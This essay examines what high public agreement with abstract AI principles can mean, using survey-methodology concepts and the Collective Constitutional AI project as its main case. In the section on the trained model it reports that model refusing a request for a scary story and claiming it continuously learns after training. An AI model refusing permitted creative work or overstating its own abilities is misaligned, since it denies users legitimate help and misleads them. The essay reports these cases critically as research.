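# Nonattitudes, Acquiescence and Social Desirability in Public Support for Abstract AI Principles

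## What an agreement figure can and cannot mean

Companies, governments and researchers now consult the public on how artificial intelligence (AI) should behave. They often show people short statements of principle, such as "AI should be fair", and count how many agree. For most such statements, far more people agree than disagree, and developers have turned some of them into rules for training chatbots. But survey researchers have known since the 1950s that people agree with statements for reasons other than holding a view. They may have no opinion, tend to say yes, or like how the words sound. *Endorsement* is the neutral term for an answer of "agree", "support" or "important", whatever the reason for it.

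In July 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about a thousand American adults to vote on rules for a chatbot. One participant proposed that "The AI should be as objective and unbiased regardless of topic". Of the 169 people who voted on this statement, 154 (91%) agreed, 11 disagreed and 4 passed. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers merged it with three similar statements and trained a model to prefer whichever response is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic".

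### Four readings of 91%

The obvious reading is that these people know roughly what a slanted answer looks like and object to it. On this reading they have an *attitude*, a lasting evaluation of something that shows in repeated answers and in choices. A person with an attitude to chatbot bias would give the same answer months later, and might switch chatbots after noticing that one slanted the news. Some evidence supports this reading. Verasight's *Above all, Americans want government AI to be unbiased* reports a September 2023 poll of 2,000 American adults, in which respondents had to choose the single most important quality for AI in government decision-making. Being unbiased came first with 31%, ahead of accuracy (27%) and accountability to elected officials (16%). Choosing one quality over the others is harder to do without thinking than agreeing with a statement. But the poll doesn't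 show what the 31% meant by "unbiased". Some may have pictured a benefits system that turns down more Black applicants, others one that favours Democrats.

Agreement could also mean only that people share a goal. A *valence issue* is one on which nearly everyone wants the same end, so agreement doesn't show how people's positions differ. Hardly anyone wants biased AI, so a developer who learns that the public wants unbiased AI doesn't learn where members of the public disagree. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adult citizens how much they trust AI to make unbiased decisions, 32% answered a great deal or a fair amount, 56% answered not much or not at all, and 12% were not sure. This is disagreement about how AI performs rather than about what "unbiased" means, but it shows how divided people can be even when hardly anyone disputes the goal.

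Alternatively, many of the voters may have had no view and answered anyway. A *nonattitude* is an answer from someone with no prior view, who makes it up on the spot or picks at random. For example, a person who has never thought about chatbots and politics might click "agree" because the statement is on the screen. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that voters' answers varied from one interview to the next in the late 1950s. An overlapping idea is *satisficing*, which means giving an answer that is good enough to get past the question, with little thought. People can do this even when they have a view. AI has made satisficing easier. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) collected 300 responses to a pilot survey on the benefits and risks of AI, and discarded 12 because they looked AI-generated or copied from the internet.

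Two facts about the chatbot consultation count against the no-view reading, though neither settles the matter. Participants had a "Pass / Unsure" button, and only four of the 169 used it on this statement. The organisers had also screened people beforehand, admitting only those who said that they had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account of the project, reports that pilot participants were confused and sent in off-topic statements when there was no screen. But people can talk about ChatGPT without having a view on what an unbiased answer is, and they have little reason to notice that they lack one when the statement is pleasant and easy. The screen also has a drawback, because the people it removed are part of the public too.

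A deeper objection to the idea of a nonattitude concerns how people answer survey questions. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites the political scientist John Zaller's view that people average over whatever considerations are on their minds at that moment. On that account, even an improvised answer carries some information about the person. Someone who has never considered chatbot bias may draw on experience of unfair bosses and partisan television, though different considerations on another day could reverse the answer.

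The remaining possibility is that the question produced the answer. *Acquiescence* is the tendency to answer "agree" or "yes" whatever the statement says. An acquiescent respondent agrees both that chatbots should give their opinion when asked and that they should keep it to themselves. *Social desirability bias* means shaping an answer to look good to others or to oneself, as when a manager who uses a hiring tool she suspects is skewed tells an interviewer that AI must treat everyone equally. In an example from outside AI, cited in the review by Dreksler and colleagues, the polling firm Ipsos regularly adds a made-up politician to its polls. In 2022, 6% of respondents claimed to know "a great deal" about this politician and another 6% "a fair amount". The review also cites a Pew Research Center finding that 4% to 7% of respondents in online opt-in polls give bogus answers that lean systematically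 positive. Error of that size could not produce 91% agreement by itself, but it could matter a good deal when comparing 91% with 86%.

Question format can also change a figure, even when people answer honestly and carefully. In a survey of 51,993 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 48% hope AI will cure diseases and 64% worry that it will take jobs. These figures do not show that fear is more common than hope, because respondents could pick only three hopes from a list of 17 but could flag as many of 20 fears as they liked. They also rated each fear on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted every answer above the lowest point as worry. Anthropic warns that the two sets of figures are not comparable.

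The 91% is probably a mixture of all these things, and a little algebra shows how far the mixture could vary. Suppose that a share *h* of the voters held a view on the statement and that all of them agreed. Suppose that the others had no view, and that a share *a* of those people agreed anyway. Then

agreement = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a*

and, with agreement at 0.91, *h* = (0.91 − *a*) / (1 − *a*). If people without a view agree half the time, as though tossing a coin, then 82% of the voters held one. If they agree four times in five, the share falls to 55%. If they agree nine times in ten, it falls to 10%. These values of *a* are only illustrations, but an agreement figure gives no way of choosing between them. One needs a separate estimate of how people without a view respond to that particular sentence, and a sentence that sounds good presumably pushes *a* up. Even *h* is generous to the principle,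 since it includes everyone who wants the shared goal and has no idea what it would involve.

A high agreement figure does not by itself show that participants lack real views, because agreement would also be nearly unanimous if nearly everyone held the view. The participants also did not agree with every statement, and "AI should have emotion", for instance, received too little agreement to become a rule.

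### What a rule would be tracking

Which reading is right matters more for a training rule than for a newspaper headline. A rule built from a public statement should make a model behave as people want, which is possible only if they want something in particular. If the 154 held a specific view, a developer can find out whether the rule is wrong by showing people the model's answers and asking if that is what they meant. If they agreed only on a general direction, the developer has to supply the specifics, which the public has not approved. If they had no view, or the wording drew the answer out of them, there is no preference for the rule to match, and a different wording might have led to a different rule with equally high agreement.

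*Operationalization* is the step from an abstract idea to something researchers can measure or train on, such as rewriting "AI should be unbiased" as an instruction for choosing between two chatbot responses. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the idea it is said to measure. A poll question about "bias in AI" would have little construct validity as a measure of concern about political slant if half the respondents were thinking of hiring software. Huang and colleagues acknowledge problems with both. They write that their choices in selecting, merging and rewording the public's statements could each undermine the claim that the final rules represent what the public prefers, and that they had no direct way to measure whether the trained model followed its rules.

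The word "unbiased" leaves room for different interpretations. The organisers sorted ten public statements under the heading "Objectivity or lack of bias". One was that the AI should always present every side of a situation, and another was that it should stay unbiased and state only proven facts. The final list included both ideas, as a rule favouring balanced information that "reflects all sides of a situation" and a rule favouring the response that "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion".

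A response can often both reflect all sides and stick to facts, but the two rules conflict when a user asks whether the moon landing was faked. The first requires giving the hoax theory a hearing, and the second requires saying that the landing happened. The organisers included each rule independently and left such trade-offs to the model. The model trained on the public's rules said at length that the landing happened, while the comparison model, trained on Anthropic's own rules, refused to answer. On survey questions about politics, however, the model trained on the public's rules refused more often. Huang and colleagues consider the two behaviours consistent, because objectivity means reporting evidence where it exists and staying out of subjective matters. That distinction is sensible, but it is much less clear how it applies to questions about rent control or immigration and wages, which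 have both an evidence base and two political camps.

Specialists also disagree about what "unbiased" means. Anthropic, in a post on political even-handedness, treats it as a matter of even-handedness across political positions, and offers an automated test that runs thousands of prompts covering hundreds of political stances. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argues that if one side really has better facts and arguments, those should persuade, and that a news bot that could never change a reader's mind would be dysfunctional. On this view, a shift in users' views towards one candidate is not by itself evidence of bias. The two ideas may well coincide for most questions, but they can conflict where the evidence favours one party's position, because a model that presents the evidence faithfully will help one side more than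 the other. A person who endorsed "AI should be unbiased" has not chosen between these ideas and may not have noticed that they differ.

### How far researchers have tested their own questions

Survey methodologists can distinguish between readings of an agreement figure by asking the same people again, reversing the wording, offering a "don't know" option, or asking them to choose between principles. Research on AI opinion has used these methods sparingly.

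The broadest evidence comes from a January 2025 review by Dreksler and colleagues, which covers 1,872 survey items on AI from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. They concluded that broad AI opinion polling has few established ways to measure the same idea across studies, and that the ideas themselves have generally had little testing for validity or for reliability (whether a measure gives consistent results). Only 11% of the questions offered an "I don't know" option. Single questions were used in 65% of the surveys and an index combining several in 35%, although combining answers is a standard way to reduce noise. Of the questions, 88% concerned what people think or believe and 7% what they do, which is a weakness if an attitude is supposed to show in choices. In one study the review mentions, people's willingness to use autonomous AI applications was consistently lower than their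 support for policies permitting them.

The database covers English-language questions and stops at 2023. Academic publications supply 92% of its public opinion surveys, so it is less informative about commercial polling. Psychologists have also built several multi-question scales to measure attitudes to AI, but the reviewers consider the scales' practical benefits unclear so far.

Tahaei and colleagues are mainly concerned with who gets represented in AI surveys and who holds power over the results, and most of their recommendations follow from that. They also reviewed the methods reported in 44 academic papers that used public surveys on AI. Thirty-eight did not report testing their materials before collecting data. Researchers sometimes test a questionnaire without mentioning it, so 38 is an upper bound on how many skipped the step. Fourteen papers claimed a representative sample. One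 reported four rounds of the same survey, and another compared answers before and after the 2020 American elections. The review leaves out pollsters such as Pew and Gallup. In an appendix of known survey problems, the paper notes that whether people agree with a statement may depend on whether it is worded positively or negatively, which bears directly on principles for AI.

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* describes an early experiment in which three groups were asked whether they agreed that a technology should be carefully managed. The technology was AI for one group, robots for another, and both for the third. The change made no difference to agreement, and between 10% and 13% of each group answered "don't know". This may be good news, since a trivial change of wording did not affect people's opinion. But respondents may also have been agreeing with "carefully managed"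 and would have said the same of most powerful machines. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to change the other half of the sentence, for instance to say that too much management holds the technology back.

Repeated surveys, at least, are less scarce in America than they were at the time of the review. In January 2025 Dreksler and colleagues knew of no survey that tracked American attitudes to AI over time, while Germany had had a monthly one from 2020 to 2024 and Britain had several government efforts. In June 2026 Anthropic published the first wave of its large American survey and promised to repeat it regularly. In August, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reported results from a probability-based panel, whose members are recruited by random selection. The center asked 1,330 American adults the same core questions on AI in February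 and March as it asked 1,320 in June and July. The published tables give totals for each wave, with breakdowns by party, age and AI use. Totals can hold steady even when many people switch between "agree" and "disagree", as long as the switches cancel out. Finding nonattitudes would therefore require matching the same people's answers across waves.

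## Rules for a chatbot chosen by a thousand Americans

The 91% vote for an unbiased chatbot came from a project called Collective Constitutional AI. It was named after Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a chatbot on a written list of principles, or "constitution". Anthropic's staff had compiled the list used for Claude. In 2023, the public's votes produced an alternative list, and the organisers trained one model on each list and compared the two. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) covered the results that October. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) was drawn to the idea of a constitution that "better reflects the public's values".

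In this case, that depends on what happened between the votes and the training. The organisers published nearly every decision they made, which makes the project unusually easy to criticise.

### From 1,127 statements to 275

A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which its tools did not track. Everyone had passed the screen for familiarity with generative AI, which required having recently both read about it and discussed it. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the people who passed it were probably more interested in AI than Huang and colleagues assumed.

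Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform that shows people short statements written by other participants. They can agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own statements, but they do not reply to one another. The organisers required each person to vote 30 times before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. They averaged 38 votes each (the paper gives an average of 34), so many people probably stopped soon after their thirtieth vote.

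The organisers wrote 21 "seed" statements to show the first voters what a usable statement looked like. Seven drew on Anthropic's constitution. The organisers wanted a varied set, and labelled eight as potentially controversial, including one on prioritising marginalised communities and one on protecting free speech even when content is offensive. They thought the seeds probably made no material difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them.

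The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the submissions, using criteria that the organisers had set in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything that training could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Where it could, it rewrote statements instead of deleting them, changing "Never sexually harass", for example, to "The AI should never sexually harass users". This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total. If all the votes were on those 275, each statement received around 140 votes, and a typical participant saw about one in seven of the statements.

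### The score that decided what got in

The organisers ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, a score that Polis calculates from the votes. Polis first places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and then uses a clustering algorithm to divide the map into opinion groups. In this case it found two. The score for a statement *s* is the product of the groups' estimated agreement rates:

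GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

More groups mean more terms to multiply. A score of 1 means that everyone in every group agrees, and a score of 0 means that at least one group has nobody who agrees.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, from the nonprofit behind Polis, estimates each rate by adding 1 to the number of agree votes and dividing by the total number of votes plus 2. A statement without votes therefore starts at one half. For the "objective and unbiased" statement, which had 154 agree votes out of 169, the adjustment only lowers the rate from 91.1% to 90.6% (155/171). Because the total includes passes, someone who is unsure and passes lowers the rate as much as someone who disagrees.

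Multiplying the groups' agreement rates is meant to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", and it does this well. Suppose one group contains 90% of participants, all of whom agree with a statement, and a second group contains the other 10%, of whom 60% agree. Overall agreement is 96%, but the score is only 0.60.

Huang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.723 by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then working down the ranking of public statements until they had 95 ideas too. They wanted the two lists to be similar in length so that training would be more likely to work. They did not derive the cut-off from a theory of how much agreement is enough, and they acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point. The square root of 0.723 is 0.85, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each.

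| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 100% | 73% | 0.73 | Yes |
| 90% | 80% | 0.72 | No |
| 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |
| 95% | 40% | 0.38 | No |

The threshold was high. The Computational Democracy Project describes the score as favouring options with 70% to 80% approval across all groups, but a statement with 80% approval in both groups would have fallen well short. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half failed.

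The score protects a minority from a majority, but not against agreement from people who hold no view, because such agreement raises the rate in both groups. For example, only a quarter of each group might hold a view on a pleasant, vague statement, all of them in favour. If 80% of the rest agree because it sounds right, agreement in each group is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 85%, roughly the cut-off. A specific statement on which everyone holds a view and 80% of each group is in favour would score 0.64 and drop out, although more than three times as many people hold the view it expresses. These numbers are invented, but nobody could tell from the votes alone which kind of statement had got in.

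Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticise the score on different grounds in *The Structure of Bridging*. It relies on a single division of people into groups, which may miss other important splits. It can also favour lopsided support. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. If 60% of each group approves, the score is 0.36. If everyone in the small group approves but only 43% of the large one does, the score rises to 0.43. Blair and colleagues propose instead measuring how much a statement's supporters disagree with one another on everything else. In their tests, this held up better than Polis's method when votes were missing, as about six in seven possible votes were here. But their measure would not filter out vague, agreeable statements either. Every pair of supporters adds to a statement's total, so a statement that everyone approves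 of gets the highest possible score.

### What cleared the bar

The selected statements became 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists in full. Some are almost impossible to reject, such as choosing the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" or the one that is "most acceptable". People can agree that a chatbot should have good qualities without having any view about chatbots, and a developer can't learn from their agreement which qualities they consider good.

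The score also selected principles with more content than "most worthwhile". One favours responses that ask for clarification when a question is unclear, another those that encourage users to consult other sources, and a third those most accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic's own list had no specific focus on accessibility, so the public raised a concern that the professionals had largely passed over.

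The seed statements show more clearly what the score filtered out. Of the 13 seeds the organisers did not label controversial, nine reappear in the constitution almost word for word, including those against torture, racist remarks and threatening humanity. Of the eight controversial seeds, only half a principle about conspiracy theories remains. Marginalised communities, historical injustice, non-Western perspectives, support for democracy and the free-speech statement are all missing. The nine near-verbatim seeds among the 75 principles also suggest that the seeds mattered somewhat more than the organisers expected, although participants might well have proposed the same ideas without them.

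Two of the controversial seeds were opposites. One told the AI to put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other to put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed for lack of consensus between the groups. Yet the final list includes a principle that the AI should encourage "the common good between humans" and another that it should respect human autonomy. Each value cleared the bar when nobody had to give up anything for it, and each failed when it had to beat the other. (The two seeds also come close to being a *reversed pair*, a statement and its opposite put to the same people or to random halves of a sample, which researchers use to measure acquiescence.)

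If Americans are divided over liberty and welfare, a company arguably shouldn't train a chatbot to take one side, and leaving both statements out respects that division. But users will still ask about cases where the values conflict, and the constitution contains only a widely agreed principle for each value, with nothing on how to weigh them. It has the same gap on speech, where one principle favours responses that "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter" and another requires "manners in every scenario". The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* notes that observers have asked whether Polis is a tool for surveying a population or for developing consensus. In a survey, the statements that split people are among the most informative results, but the organisers discarded them here.

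Huang and colleagues also calculated a *polarization index* for each statement:

PI = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The index is 1 when the two sides are equal and 0 when everyone votes the same way. For the "objective and unbiased" statement it is 1 − (154 − 11)/169, or 0.15. The median across all statements was 0.25, the same as if 87.5% agreed and 12.5% disagreed. A second version multiplies the index by the share of people who did not pass, on the grounds that passing signals indecision rather than conflict. Its median was 0.23.

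The organisers conclude from these low values that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave, and that public participation in AI could potentially "transcend partisan divides". The index doesn't support conclusions that strong, because it measures whether people voted alike on the statements they saw, and many of those statements left out the divisive part. It is also low for a statement that nearly everyone rejects, such as one proposing that AI should be an ordained minister. The adjusted version would equal 0 if everyone passed on a statement, the same value as for unanimous agreement. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people passed on, but they released the data so that others could.

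### How ten statements about bias became four

After selecting statements, the organisers merged those that overlapped, partly to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it. Three people did this independently and settled their differences by consensus. They reduced the ten statements on objectivity and bias to four. They merged "AI should not have bias", "The AI should be unbiased" and half of a longer statement into the one with the 91% vote, which became the rule about being unbiased "regardless of topic". They merged the other half with a statement about not treating the AI as a sole source of information. The remaining statements went into the rules on reflecting all sides and on sticking to facts.

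Most of this editing is sensible, but it removed some meaning. One participant had written that the AI should provide balanced information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum", and another had mentioned "political disagreement". Combined with a third statement, these became a demand for information that reflects all sides of "a situation". None of the 75 final principles mentions politics, so a participant who had political slant in mind ended up supporting a rule that applies equally to nonpolitical topics such as the moon landing. Another had asked the AI to show concern for all and keep its opinion out of things, but the merger dropped the concern for all.

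Participants voted on the original statements, not the merged sentences, and the organisers assumed that support would carry over. In Anthropic's account of the project, Huang and colleagues write that keeping duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that they don't know if they struck the right balance. If the number of people who write a statement is a sign of how much an idea matters, ten separate statements about objectivity might have deserved more weight than four principles.

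The last change was to the grammar. Constitutional AI needs instructions for choosing between two responses, so the organisers reworded "AI should be respectful", for example, as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They kept the rewording to a minimum to avoid adding views of their own, and could hardly have changed less. But the new wording alters the meaning. Two polite answers can both satisfy "AI should be respectful", while a model following the instruction should always choose the more respectful one. This is mostly harmless for respect, but it's a problem for qualities that people want only up to a point.

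### What the trained model did

During training, a grader model compares two possible responses to a prompt and selects the one that better fits a given principle, and the chatbot learns from these selections. The two models had the same data, settings and prompts, so any difference between them should come from the constitutions. Huang and colleagues later called the shared prompts "likely a mistake", because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of them. The results help show how a phrase turned into behaviour, but both models were small and date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots people use now.

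Two tests could each count as a check on "unbiased". The first, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), measures stereotyping by asking questions about a text that does not contain the answers. If a passage mentions an old man and a young man but not which of them struggled with his phone, a model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. The model trained on the public's constitution scored lower for bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions, including age, race, religion and disability.

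OpinionQA, the second test, compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The model trained on the public's constitution gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its refusals on political questions, since a refusal doesn't resemble most people's answers. The pattern across groups was nearly the same for both models, whose answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives.

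Voters could have meant different things by "unbiased", and the rule does not settle which meaning is right. Those who had stereotypes in mind could be pleased with the model's improvement on BBQ. Those who wanted the chatbot to stop leaning towards liberals got no measurable improvement, and those who wanted it to reflect people like them got a model that reflected every group slightly less. It is also unclear whether the "unbiased" rule caused the improvement on BBQ, because the public's constitution had separate principles on racism, equality and disability. The organisers suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the comparatively large drop in disability bias.

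Human raters, recruited through a different platform, found the two about equally helpful in 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Huang and colleagues do not report asking any of the 1,002 participants whether the model behaved as they had intended, which would have been the most direct test.

Further down the list, the public's constitution tells the model to choose the response that is "least scary", a phrase that was easy to endorse and that the grader could apply to anything. When the organisers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution apologised and declined, while the other model wrote about a girl named Sarah who is home alone at night and hears a strange noise downstairs. People who agreed that AI shouldn't be scary were probably thinking of sinister machines, and few of them can have wanted to ban scary stories. This is only one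 prompt, and the organisers had designed prompts to bring out differences between the models. Principles about violence may also have contributed, since the refusal mentioned graphic violence.

The model also answered a question about itself poorly. One principle in its constitution favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked if it could learn new things, the model replied "Absolutely!" and added that it was designed to continuously learn and improve. The comparison model answered, more accurately, that it could not learn from experience after training. Admitting mistakes and improving is admirable in a person, but rewarding the appearance of it led a chatbot whose training had finished to give a misleading answer, even though its constitution also repeatedly calls for truthfulness.

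The organisers anticipated much of this criticism. They write that people may agree on a high-level principle but disagree about how to implement it. They add that they could have shown participants examples of model behaviour to connect the principles with their consequences, and that letting participants deliberate might have produced a more considered view. According to the Computational Democracy Project, organisers usually hand the results of a Polis exercise to a dialogue among stakeholders, citizens or decision-makers. In this project, the results went to the training process instead. The project succeeded in its aim of demonstrating that public input could reach a model at all.

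### Later attempts to get closer to behaviour

Two later projects tried to tie principles more closely to what people like and dislike in actual responses. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) presents the first, Grounded Constitutional AI, a method for drawing principles from large amounts of text that people have already written. Half of its principles come from a dataset in which people compared two chatbot responses and explained their choice. The other half come from PRISM, a survey in which people described in their own words what principles AI should follow. A language model rewrites these texts as short principles, an algorithm groups similar ones, the language model summarises each group, and a scoring step selects which principles to keep.

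Words such as "fair", "bias" and "discriminate" appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM descriptions but in only 0.7% of the explanations for preferring one response to another. Bell and colleagues infer that ordinary conversations rarely raise the issue of fairness, especially with models that developers have already trained to behave well. That is plausible, and it would mean that people care about bias but don't often have reason to mention it. But we would also expect this gap if people bring up fairness mainly when asked for principles. The word counts can't separate the two explanations because they come from different people doing different tasks.

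To test the method, Bell and colleagues compared its ten principles with ten from an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers principles from people's choices without their explanations. The older method's principles were all about style and helpfulness, such as "Use engaging, explanatory language throughout". Fifty people each rated six principles, one at a time, on a five-point scale. Personal agreement averaged 4.4 for the new list and 4.6 for the older one, but the difference was not statistically significant. All 20 principles averaged above 4. (The paper's appendix is inconsistent about which list six of the principles belong to, but the averages are close either way.) Despite the similar ratings, when a separate group of 51 people saw both lists side by side, 41 preferred the new one for their own use.

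The new list included a principle to "Act impartially and without bias, upholding ethical standards in its behavior". It ranked 18th of the 20 across all the questions, but with about 15 people rating each principle, the order is too uncertain to rely on, and personal agreement with this one was still 4.4. Participants also rated how far each principle "treats all affected parties equally and without bias", which nearly paraphrases the principle itself. It scored 3.8 on this fairness rating, while the ten style principles averaged 4.3, so the rating was not measuring what its name suggests. Perhaps some raters doubted that an AI could be impartial, and others saw nothing unfair about a style principle such as writing clear paragraphs.

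Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each list. On BBQ, the model whose list included "without bias" did no better than the one whose list didn't mention bias, with bias scores of 0.063 and 0.061 on ambiguous questions. This makes it less likely that an instruction to be unbiased alone explains the 2023 result, although the models and training methods differed. On 100 prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, however, the researchers found discriminatory content in none of the first model's responses and 6% of the second's. They regard the method's output only as candidate principles, and write that its scores do not count as support from the public, who would still have to discuss and ratify the list.

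In February 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a consultation about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their ranking, but did not vote on the Model Spec's principles.

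On Polis, someone with no view who clicks "Agree" out of habit raises the statement's score. In a ranking task, the same person ordering four responses at random would agree with the Model Spec only by chance, which lowers the measured agreement. Participants who ranked responses also saw what each option meant in practice, which Huang and colleagues wished they had offered.

To compare the rankings with its principles, OpenAI had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high for prompts related to fairness and objectivity, and to honesty and humility, but lower for political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The high agreement on fairness and objectivity is better evidence that people really prefer fair and objective answers than votes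 for the word "unbiased" are. The lower agreement elsewhere suggests that disagreement arises when objectivity is politically contentious, as when a user asks the chatbot to criticise a conspiracy theory.

The 80% figure has its own weaknesses. If it counts pairs of responses, two random rankings would agree half the time. The ranker had learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Model Spec. OpenAI also admits that its principles allow more than one ranking. Its example is the statement that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers could interpret in many ways. A different ranker might therefore have produced a different figure from the same document.

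OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of them after an internal review. Turning rankings back into rules posed the 2023 problem in reverse, because someone had to decide which general principle lay behind a set of particular choices. OpenAI did not check the final wording with participants, and acknowledges that it may not match what they meant. Participants had also judged each behaviour separately, without weighing one principle against another. Like the Polis voters and the people who rated principles for Bell and colleagues, they answered only once, so nobody knows how many would have given the same answers a few months later.

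## Voters asked the same question three times: Converse's panel of 1956 to 1960

The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed a national sample of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, asking the same people the same policy questions each time. Survey researchers call this design a panel. Nobody re-interviewed the people who voted on the chatbot's rules.

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) reported that people often changed sides when asked the same question again. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Philip Converse used this result to answer an objection to his finding that knowing an ordinary person's view on one issue helped little in predicting their view on another. The objection was that each person might combine opinions in a private way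 that made sense to them, but in that case their answers should at least have stayed the same between interviews. He thought that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side, but he inferred this from their voting records because he had no repeated interviews with politicians.

People's attachment to a political party was by far the most stable measure in the panel. Among the policy questions, answers were most stable on school desegregation and much less stable on foreign aid. The least stable answers were to a question that asked people whether they agreed that the government "should leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to ...". This was the most ideological question in the set and the closest to an abstract principle. Converse suspected that many people had never thought about it before and would never think about it again unless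 an interviewer asked.

The correlation between answers to this question in 1956 and 1958 was 0.24, where 0 means that the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. On the panel's policy questions generally, a person's 1956 answer predicted their 1960 answer as well as their 1958 answer did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answer should have been the weaker predictor. For example, if changes over each two-year interval had left a correlation of 0.24, the correlation over four years would have been 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.06. Smith (1981) adds in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate that followed, that the national totals had hardly moved, so changes of opinion in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other almost exactly.

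### Believers and coin-tossers

Converse found only two simple explanations that fitted the data. One was that some people deliberately switched sides at every interview, remembering each time what they had said two years earlier, which he dismissed as nonsensical. He called the other the "black and white" model, in which some people have a firm view and never change it, and everyone else answers at random. In a companion paper, written in 1963 and published in 1970, he called the random answers "non-attitudes".

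The model is easy to work through for a yes-or-no question. Suppose that a share *s* of people never change and are evenly split between the two sides, and that the rest toss a coin at each interview. Half of the coin-tossers will switch sides between any two interviews, so

share who switch = (1 − *s*) / 2

share who stay = (1 + *s*) / 2

correlation = *s*

With *s* at 0.24, 24 people in every 100 hold a fixed view and 76 answer by coin toss. Between any two interviews, 38 people switch answers and 62 repeat their answer. These numbers are the same whether the interviews are two or four years apart, because each toss is independent of the last. This explains the pattern that puzzled Converse.

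Unlike gradual change, the model also predicts that the 1958 answers of people who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 will be useless for predicting their 1960 answers, because all of those people must be coin-tossers. The 62 people who stayed are the 24 with fixed views and 38 coin-tossers who happened to land on the same side twice. Half of those 38 should switch in 1960, leaving 43 who stay and 19 who don't, a correlation of (43 − 19)/62, or 0.39. Converse's own calculation predicted correlations of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for the stayers, and the actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49.

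That is a very close fit, but only for the power and housing question, which Converse had picked for the test because it seemed least likely to involve real changes of mind. On other questions the two correlations might be, say, 0.07 and 0.35. He attributed the gap to a small third group who had sincerely changed their minds, for instance after the crisis over school desegregation at Little Rock, but admitted he had no firm mathematical test of this.

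Converse concluded that less than 20% of the electorate had a real view on power and housing, but that figure depends a good deal on how one counts. Pierce and Rose (1974) broke it down in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*. Of the roughly 1,100 people who gave all three interviews, some 80 never offered an opinion on the question, about 420 offered one in some interviews but not others, and another 140 answered "depends" at some point. Only about 460 took a side every time. The model classed some 250 of these as answering at random, which left slightly more than 200 with an attitude.

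So Converse counted more than half of the 1,100 people as having no attitude because they had declined at least once to take a side, and less than a quarter because their answers looked random. Someone who said "it depends" in 1958 may well have thought harder about public housing than neighbours who agreed with the statement. Among people who took a side every time, Converse judged that nearly half had an attitude. That group is the better comparison for the vote on an "objective and unbiased" chatbot, because only four of the 169 people in that vote passed instead of taking a side.

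Nearly half is also much more than the 24% in the simplified model. In *Comment*, a reply to his critics, Converse (1974) explained that he had sorted people by the side they took but calculated the correlations from four possible answers, which separated strong agreement from weak. A person who moved from strong to weak agreement would lower the correlation without changing sides. The two-answer model therefore shows how the argument works but can't reproduce his numbers exactly.

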